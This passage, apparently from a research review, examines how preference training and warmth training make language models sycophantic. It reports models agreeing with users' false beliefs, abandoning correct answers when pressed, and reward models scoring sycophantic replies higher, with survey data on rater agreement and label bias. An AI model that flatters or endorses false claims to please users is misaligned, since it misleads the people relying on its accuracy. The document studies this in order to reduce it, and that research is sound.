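Afterwards, the company said it would treat personality or reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

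OpenAI also changed its training. For GPT-5, released that August, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, an approach similar to the agreement penalty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Developers can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy, at least as OpenAI measures it, while still using users' preferences as a source of reward.

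### The reply that the labels are at fault

Defenders of preference training answer that it reproduces the preferences in the labels, so the remedy is better labels. Shapira and colleagues' theory supports much of this argument. In their equations, the same training would make a model less sycophantic if raters reliably preferred corrections to endorsements. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, interprets the result the same way. Even in the tests above, the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

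Labels differ a great deal between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade how much replies in three large preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable reply was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
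|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right, and there a model should agree. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims, +23.4, is large. If ties count as half a vote for each side, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 62% of the time, the same tilt as in the severance example. As a rough illustration, with β = 2 this tilt would raise a 30% share of agreeing replies to 53%, whereas the Community Alignment labels would lower it to 28%. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, which fits the conjecture about authors who label, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to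 confirm it.

This evidence undermines the claim that no amount of preference data can help. More labels of the same kind will not remove a bias that raters share, but labels collected from other people under other instructions may. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance between messages where agreement is right and messages where it is wrong. They did not train models on the three datasets, so they have not shown that the differences would persist after training.

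For personal advice, the labels look less biased towards endorsement than critics might expect. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice in three other preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. Raters therefore seem to have rewarded comfort more clearly than agreement about the facts. A model may still not learn to comfort users without agreeing with them, and researchers have found that training for warmth can itself increase sycophancy.

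Preference labels also do not explain all sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model already shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly did not abandon a correct answer when the user objected, but every later version did, including those trained only to imitate example replies. Training on preferences may strengthen that habit, but did not start it in those models.

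Reward models of similar size also vary widely in how often they stop favouring the right answer to a question when the user suggests a wrong one. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama switched on 50% of questions in a general-knowledge test, and another switched on 24%. The two models have the same size and family, so the difference probably comes from the data or training method.

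Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by models. This approach has had mixed results. Papadatos and Freedman found that choosing replies with a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences reduced sycophancy. But in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled replies under written principles that discourage sycophancy, and a reward model fitted to its choices still scored replies higher for being sycophantic. Because that reward was a weighted list of named criteria, the researchers could see the positive weight on sycophancy and propose a constraint to prevent it.

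Written criteria can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable qualities, including empathy and supportiveness, because judges who valued them seemed likely to favour sycophancy. They then asked a language model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write a rubric for each quality. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user. The team trained a small model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, against 36.9% for the others, and the gap for supportiveness was 6 points. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

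## Whether raters agree, and what a model learns when they do not

Disagreement between raters is a problem for preference training, as is a taste they share. The right way to handle disagreement depends on whether the raters in the minority made a mistake or wanted something different, as with the three who chose the job-loss reply about severance terms.

### How closely people agree about empathy

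The most detailed comparison is Kumar and colleagues' study of judges, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, one for each of the written frameworks described earlier. In all 200 conversations, a human supporter responds to someone with a problem. The frameworks contain 21 questions in total, each asked about 50 conversations, so each of the three experts gave 1,050 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions, and crowdworkers gave another 2,844 ratings.

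The table gives weighted kappa for seven of the questions and the median across all 21. The first column shows the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare Gemini's ratings and the crowd's average ratings with the experts' median rating.

| Question | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
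| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), the models judged empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. That is a fair summary, but Gemini's 0.60 does not mean it judges better than an expert, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, and its prompt included three examples scored by experts. Across the 21 questions,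 Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where they agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.17 for the crowd). It did badly at judging whether the supporter had dismissed the person's emotions, one of the faults a developer would most want an automatic judge to catch.

The experts' agreement of 0.58 may understate what experts can achieve, because they worked from a brief overview, without the rounds of joint practice that are usual in communication research. Trained raters using another scheme for comforting messages have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. However, the sample made the experts' task easier than preference labelling. For three of the datasets, the researchers deliberately included conversations that earlier crowdworkers had rated very high or very low. These are easier to tell apart than two drafts from one model, which may both be competent.

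The crowd's median was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, which does not match its results for the 21 questions.) Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap with the experts. Part of the gap came from the crowd's generous ratings. For example, crowdworkers found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations, while experts found them in 20%. But on emotional reactions, the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.70, its best result. Those crowdworkers' brief training seems to have been enough for them to recognise warmth.

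Other statistics can hide such differences. The F1 score, a common measure of automatic judges, combines missed cases and false alarms. Kumar and colleagues used it to compare the crowd with one expert on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. The score was 16 out of 100 when the seven-point ratings had to match exactly. When the ratings were reduced to yes or no, it ranged from 45 to 95, depending on the cutoff.

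### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

EPITOME's explorations and interpretations are both supposed to be features of the text, yet the experts' median kappa was 0.76 for explorations and 0.29 for interpretations. An exploration is usually a question, which makes it easy to identify. In reply A to the user who lost a job, raters can all find "What part of it stays with you most?" and need only judge how specific it is. Interpretations have no such marker. "No wonder you keep going back over it" might show that the supporter understands why the user replays the meeting, or it might repeat the user's words with sympathy added. To decide which, the rater has to guess what the supporter understood and how the user would take it.

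In one EPITOME conversation, the supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts and the crowdworker all marked this as an exploration, but the experts called it weak and the crowdworker called it strong. They disagreed more deeply about interpretation. The experts gave weak credit for "Being alone is difficult", which paraphrases the other person's situation, while the crowdworker gave strong credit for "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the supporter.

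Despite the figure of 0.29, one pair of experts reached a kappa of 0.62 on interpretations. The third expert's kappas with those two were 0.26 and 0.29, so two of the experts applied a similar standard and one did not. Joint training might have improved their agreement, as a later study suggests. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) held workshops with practice and discussion for students who had taken psychology or counselling courses. Three of the students then rated the same 50 therapist remarks. The reliability of their average rating was 0.76 for interpretations and 0.83 for explorations.

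Averages are more reliable than single ratings, so these figures can't be compared directly with kappa. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.52 and 0.61. On that scale, the gap between the two components almost disappears. The comparison is rough because the students rated spoken therapy instead of written messages, but it suggests that much of the disagreement about interpretations comes from an unclear definition.

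Labels for questions and advice carry a clear signal, while labels for understanding carry a weak one. A reward model trained on all of them could therefore learn to reward responses that contain question marks long before it learns to reward responses that show understanding.

### Judging the same reply twice

Kumar and colleagues had each expert answer each question once. Without repeat answers from the same experts, their data cannot show whether two experts who disagreed held different standards, or whether either would have given a different answer a week later.

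*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own choices, though not on empathy. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once put to ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on details of their lives. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

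A simple model shows what 68% implies. Suppose a rater has a settled preference for each pair and reports it correctly with probability q, independently on each occasion. The two reports match if both are right or both are wrong:

chance of repeating the choice = q² + (1 − q)²

If a rater's label matches their settled preference with probability q = 0.8, two labels of the same pair agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. One label in five would then differ from the rater's settled preference, and even a perfect reward model would predict only 80% of new labels. Two people with identical preferences would disagree on 32% of pairs. The true error rate may be lower, because a switch from a preference to a tie counted as a mismatch and because people can change their minds. All these figures are uncertain because there were only ten participants.

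Some existing datasets also contain repeated judgements by accident. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored identical or very similar material twice on a scale of about 100 points. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, which collects people's ratings of chatbot replies, and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

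The team sorted 44 large inconsistencies over identical PRISM exchanges by probable cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, where a rater has no opinion but must still give a score. In another 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The team chose these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the proportions can't be generalized to all ratings. They also depend on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges merit an opinion.

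Two drafts of a condolence from the same model may be more like the greeting example than the role-model question. If they differ only in "I'm so sorry" and "I'm really sorry", most raters will have no preference, but an interface with no option for a tie will still record a preference.

Inconsistency between raters' own answers does not always average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

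### Consistent raters can still be wrong

A consistent rater may still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would pass a repeat test, so their disagreement would look like a difference in values. If the ten raters in the job-loss example were asked which reply is "better", the three who chose B might mean that it is more useful. Asked which reply shows more understanding of the user's feelings, all ten might choose A. In that case the developer should reword the question before averaging or personalising the answers.

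Raters can also make the same mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how shared working conditions could cause this. Companies often hire raters through a few vendors, which may give them similar schedules, pay and exposure to distressing material. The paper's hypothesis is that people under sustained strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate without conditions and put off any change of subject. If so, labels for empathy would partly reflect the raters' own strain.

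The argument uses a short formula. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the validating reply, f the share of labels that people give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that probability. Then

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

If p₀ is 50%, a fifth of labels come from strained raters, and strain adds 15 percentage points, then validation wins 53% of the votes, a score gap of only 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the gap recurs in every similar pair, and optimisation enlarges it. If the base model writes validating replies half the time, their share rises to 59% at β = 3 and 77% at β = 10.

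Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce the shift. Each added rater would also provide less information than an independent rater, because the same conditions affect raters together. The usual correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

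Kappa would not detect this shift, because it can't detect a taste that raters share. Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't detect it either, because those labels come from the same raters. All the numbers here are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that such strain changes preference labels. The paper proposes looking for drift within a rater's session, after distressing prompts and around policy changes. If labels stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

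### Disagreement with a reason behind it

Developers have usually treated the minority vote as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Diverging Preferences*, using two general-purpose datasets released with only combined labels. They obtained the individual judgements for MultiPref, which had four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters for each of about 12,000. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The weighted kappas were 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

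The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and worked out ten possible causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
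| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both refused in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or an unclear request. The job-loss message would fall into the first row because it contains no request. It can reasonably be read as an opening to talk, as in reply A, or as a call for practical help, as in reply B.

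This is good evidence that raters had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that each rater held a lasting preference. The researchers inferred the causes from the replies, and no rater judged a pair twice. A rater who chose the shorter reply one day might choose the longer one a few days later, and the disagreement would still be attributed to length. To support the conclusion that disagreement is "not noise", researchers would therefore need a repeat test like the one that produced the 68% figure.

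Whatever the cause of disagreement among raters, a standard reward model does not detect it. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset and tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicated that raters had disagreed. They measured the probability that a disputed pair would have a smaller gap than an agreed pair, where 0.5 is chance. Models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual vote did not help. Since the gaps were as large for disputed pairs as for agreed ones, the next stage of training would favor the higher-scoring response just as strongly in both cases.

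### What pairwise training adds up

When the disagreement is real, even a reward model that learns the vote exactly has to combine different people's wishes into one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how it does this. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions.

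A Bradley–Terry model provably ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model free to give each reply any score. Borda count depends on how often a reply wins, not on how much anyone gains from it.

Suppose 60% of users who are about to sign severance papers without reading them slightly prefer a validating reply, while the other 40% have a great deal to lose and strongly prefer a candid reply that tells them to read the terms first.

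| Reply | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Votes | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Candour | 0 | 5 | 40% | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |

Raters prefer validation to candour by 60 to 40, so the reward model scores validation higher by ln(60/40) = 0.41, even though candour does more than three times as much good on average. Starting from an even split between the two, training at β = 3 would make the model validate 77% of the time.

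No number of extra comparisons would reveal the mistake, because every vote would be the same if the 40% gained only 1 from candour. Candour's average benefit would then be 0.4, and validation would be the better reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always rank replies correctly by average benefit. Labels such as "much better" would give some indication of how much raters gain, provided that different people mean roughly the same thing by them.

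Average benefit is a disputable standard because it requires comparing one person's gain with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count gives such people less influence. Ranking by average benefit and ranking by Borda count agree if hidden context adds the same spread of opinion to every reply. That condition might hold for two equally gentle condolences, but it fails when one reply divides users and the other does not.

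Borda count can also put a reply first when most raters prefer another. Suppose a blunt reply is added to the first two, and 60% of raters rank the three validation, gentle candour, bluntness, while the other 40% rank them gentle candour, bluntness, validation. Validation beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. Gentle candour beats validation only 40% of the time but beats bluntness every time, so it scores (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 and comes first. A developer can therefore change which reply scores highest by adding a draft that nobody ranks first.

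Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely reported that they preferred bluntness to gentle candour, gentle candour's score would fall to 0.4 and validation would win. Paid raters rarely have a motive to misreport, but users who want a chatbot to behave in a certain way might.

### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each reply. In the simpler version of the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits

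P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve. A wide spread marks a reply about which people differ. The team tried this on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the model saw both sets without being told which was which, the share of variation in scores that it attributed to the text fell to 0.53, from 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. It had detected that something was missing.

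Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, the new version picked preferred replies as accurately as an ordinary reward model. It also raised the score for spotting divisive pairs from 0.46 to 0.62, which is better than guessing, though it would still miss many disputes.

Estimating a spread does not recover the stakes in the severance example. Given the true means and standard deviations of the benefits, the formula would predict that candour wins 71% of the votes, but it wins 40% because only a minority receives the large benefits. A model fitted to the votes would therefore have to get the means or the spreads wrong.

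The developer must also decide what to do with the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range, so that a reply some people would hate could not score well. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the reward under standard training favoured a harmful reply over a safe one 25% of the time. Scoring by the bottom 1% with a second version of their model reduced this to 13%. This caution suits dangerous requests, but in the severance example it would count against candour, whose benefits vary most, and favour the mild reply that nobody minds.

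Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, sought that kind of broad acceptability in emotional support. Their preference model learned from about 17,000 replies by supporters, each labelled by two to four experts. Because a few votes are a poor guide to what everyone would think, the model used patterns across the whole dataset to adjust the split of opinion on each reply. People then imagined themselves as the person seeking help and rated replies from 1 to 5. Keeping the disagreement added very little to what majority votes achieved. The overall score rose from 2.60 to 2.64, while training on majority votes left it at 2.60. Raters' estimates of how many people a reply would help rose from 2.69 to 2.78, against 2.76 with majority votes.

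Another approach leaves a single score but adjusts how far apart two replies should be. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, compute a margin from n judgements of each pair:

margin = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin is the difference between the two replies' shares of the vote, so seven votes out of ten give 0.4, a unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0. Training subtracts the margin from the score gap before calculating the loss, so the reward model has to separate the replies further when the votes agree more. Collecting several human labels for each pair would have been expensive, so a language model judged each pair ten times. Three annotators then estimated how ten people would vote on each of 150 test pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable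 answers, but barely changed for prompts with one right answer.

These gains are modest, and both the training votes and the test votes were guesses about what people would prefer. The method also still ranks the majority's choice first. If raters split 60–40 in favour of a validating reply over a candid one, the margin is 0.2 and the validating reply still ranks higher.

### Finding out what this user wants

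In the severance example, the best policy is to validate the 60% and be candid with the 40%. That gives an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, more than either reply achieves alone. It requires the model to distinguish between the two kinds of user.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* receives details from the user's past conversations along with two replies, which it compares on about a dozen features, including whether they make unwarranted assumptions about the user. For people it had not seen in training, it predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, close to the 74% rate at which people repeated their own. Ready-made reward models given the same details averaged 58.8%. The memory-aware model uses the same feature weights for everyone, however, so it adapts to a person's circumstances more than to their taste. Fitting separate weights would require many labels from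 each person, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it makes sense only if the person's preferences are stable.

Giving a model more information about users also did not guarantee replies they liked. A user who lost a job, for example, might not want a reply to mention the mortgage. When the model was instructed to use personal details where relevant, participants preferred its reply in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply without such details in 41.9%. When it was instructed to use them wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

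It is simpler to ask: "Do you want to talk about today, or shall we look at the papers before you sign?" In the example, asking would achieve the full 2.6 if users answered accurately and didn't mind the question. It would be better than always being candid if the delay and annoyance reduced that figure by less than 0.6 per user on average. People cannot always say what will help them, as the Echo-N1 team found with the user who claimed to like enthusiasm but needed calm, so a model would still have to adjust during the conversation.

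Automatic judges may discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues collected replies to ambiguous requests and had a language model score them out of 10. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In six ambiguous cases from a public benchmark, one model asked the user a question, and that model lost five of the six. A judge that reads a single reply scores the question without the better answer it could lead to. The same may be true of human raters who label one turn at a time.

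### Separating error from difference

Comparing how often raters repeat their own choices with how often they match one another would show how much of their disagreement is error. If the two rates are equal, raters' inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement. If people repeat their own choices more often than they match others, the gap reflects real differences between raters.

Suppose raters repeat their choices 68% of the time, as in the small test above, and two different raters match 60% of the time. On pairs where their settled preferences coincide, they will match 68% of the time, and on the rest 32%. If s is the share of pairs on which their preferences coincide, then

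0.68 × s + 0.32 × (1 − s) = 0.60

which gives s = 0.78. The two raters really differ on about 22% of pairs, although they disagree on 40%.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) puts part of this idea into practice for robots that must choose suitable actions around people. Every participant judged the same 20 scenarios twice, and the researchers weighted each person's choices by that person's consistency. This reduces the influence of careless raters. Unlike discarding raters who disagree with the majority, it does not penalise people for having unusual tastes.

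A test for empathy should also have each rater judge the same pairs again after several days, with the order of the replies reversed to expose a habit of picking the first. Some of the repeats should reword the question, because if a rater changes their choice when "better" becomes "more understanding", the question is faulty. The records should include how long the rater had been working and what the previous prompts contained, so that researchers can check for effects of strain. Raters should include both people who have lived through the situation and bystanders. Without such data, researchers cannot tell whether OpenAI's clinicians, who agreed 71–77% of the time, agreed about as often as their own consistency allowed or had lasting differences over what a distressed user should hear.

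## Whether highly rated warmth is accurate and good for people

Raters can agree with one another and still favour replies that mislead people or do them no good. Detecting this requires comparing warmth, or people's ratings of it, with something else. Four studies have done so, using these comparisons: the accuracy of a model's answers, endorsement that untrained readers overlook, people's well-being after a month, and the source of comfort that people choose. None of them trained a model on human preference labels for empathy, so they provide only indirect evidence about that training.

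### Warmer models make more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They define warmth as how much a model's words lead users to infer good intentions, which is broader than empathic communication. They started with 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, which contained 3,667 replies to factual, creative, technical and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with expressions of empathy, informal wording and validating language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

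The study used supervised imitation, with no rater choosing between replies and no reward model scoring them. It therefore tests how warmth affects a model, not how preference labels do. Its findings apply to preference training only if labels push a model towards similar warmth. That is plausible, since the preferred replies in the datasets that *ELEPHANT* examined contained more emotional validation.

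The team tested each model before and after warmth training on questions with known right answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

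The researchers then added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the same questions:

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Question with an expression of emotion (average) | 8.87 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong answer the user believes | 11 |
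| Question with a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so the effect of emotion came mainly from sadness. In the paper's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the belief, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees with it. The user who lost a job might write, "I feel awful tonight. Severance terms are all the same, aren't they?" The warm models did worst on messages like this, which combine sadness with a false belief.

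The abstract gives a larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. This cannot be the average effect, because no task's average reached 10 points when users asked the question alone. The range fits the worse combinations of model, task and message. The models differed widely. In the charts of individual models, GPT-4o's losses fit on a scale of about 6 points, while Qwen-32B's need about 25. The preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the same range alongside nearly the same averages. A developer who trained a model this way should expect about 7 more wrong answers per 100 plain questions, or about 12 more if the users are sad.

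### Whether warmth is the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for explanations other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

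In the most informative check, the team trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. Training on these conversations was therefore not enough on its own to cause the warm models' extra errors. The comparison is imperfect because the cold replies were also more direct and concise, either of which might help accuracy, and because the cold GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate than the warm one.

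The researchers also tested three models without warmth training, using a system prompt with the same instructions to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it had after training. The largest losses occurred when users stated a false belief, at 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and added the control they thought was missing, a version with the original replies unaltered. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each version. Averaged over the three models and three of the tests Ibrahim's team used, accuracy fell by 5.9 points after training on the warm replies, no more than the 6.3-point fall after training on the unaltered ones.

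Both results can be right. Small models seem to lose knowledge easily in further training, as Llama-8B did, and a dataset ten times larger gives them more opportunity to lose it. The cold version shows that larger models can undergo a smaller amount of the same training without harm. Shi and colleagues did not test these models on questions with added sadness, where the original study had found one of its largest effects. They did test agreement with users' opinions, but the models agreed more than 93% of the time before training, which left almost no room for an increase.

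A second experiment by the same team indicates that warmth was partly to blame. They built a smaller dataset that resembled the test tasks and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set was warm throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones where the user might be seeking agreement, and warm ones for emotional support. Uniform warmth now lowered scores on the three accuracy tests by only about half a point. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, it lowered the honesty score by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. With matched tone, the changes were −8, +20 and −6. Because the prompts were identical, the tone of the answers explains the difference.

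Shi and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to preference training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on a reward for empathy, with extra terms for length and quality. The model became more empathic, but it recalled fewer facts and its honesty score fell. They call the result preliminary because it comes from a single run.

### Endorsement that readers miss

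Factual tests rely on an answer key, which doesn't exist for much of what matters in a comforting reply. Suppose the user adds, "My manager has wanted me gone for months." Nobody outside the company can check that, but a reply can still treat it as either the user's impression or established fact.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, separate three things a supportive reply may do, which they call Soothe ("No wonder you feel pushed out"), Reframe ("Could the decision have come from higher up?") and Endorse ("They clearly had it in for you"). Each score is the average of three narrower ratings, which the team developed with a clinical psychologist. Endorse, for example, combines agreement about other people's motives, agreement about who is to blame, and language that heightens emotion.

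The team collected 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two language models from other companies scored how much each reply comforted the user (Soothe) and endorsed the user's account (Endorse). Soothe and Endorse were almost unrelated across the whole set (a correlation of 0.04).

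| Change from the default reply (standard deviations) | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend's extra endorsement came mostly from agreeing, in a measured tone, about motives and blame. Friend and therapist replies did not differ reliably in how much they intensified the emotion, so a reader watching for heated language would miss most of the extra endorsement.

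The same sentence can also get different labels depending on the user's message. In this scheme, "You did nothing wrong" counts as Reframe if the user wrote "It was all my fault", because it contradicts the user's judgement, and as Endorse if the user wrote "I did everything right and they threw me out". In the original job-loss message the user blames nobody, so strictly the sentence is neither. A rater has to compare the reply closely with the message, which takes more attention than noticing that the reply sounds kind.

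To see what ordinary readers notice, the team asked 94 American adults to judge 90 of the replies, about three people per reply. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently scored 60 of them. The majority of lay raters found a form of endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both annotators did. They found soothing in 86% of the cases where both annotators did, but also in 41% of the cases where neither did. Crowdworkers in Kumar and colleagues' study were similarly generous when rating empathy.

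The 60% figure is based on 30 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from 42% to 75%. The annotators agreed much less about Endorse (a weighted kappa of 0.40) than about Soothe (0.80), and the 30 cases are the ones where they agreed. Lay raters may do worse on the rest, but the right answer is also less clear for those.

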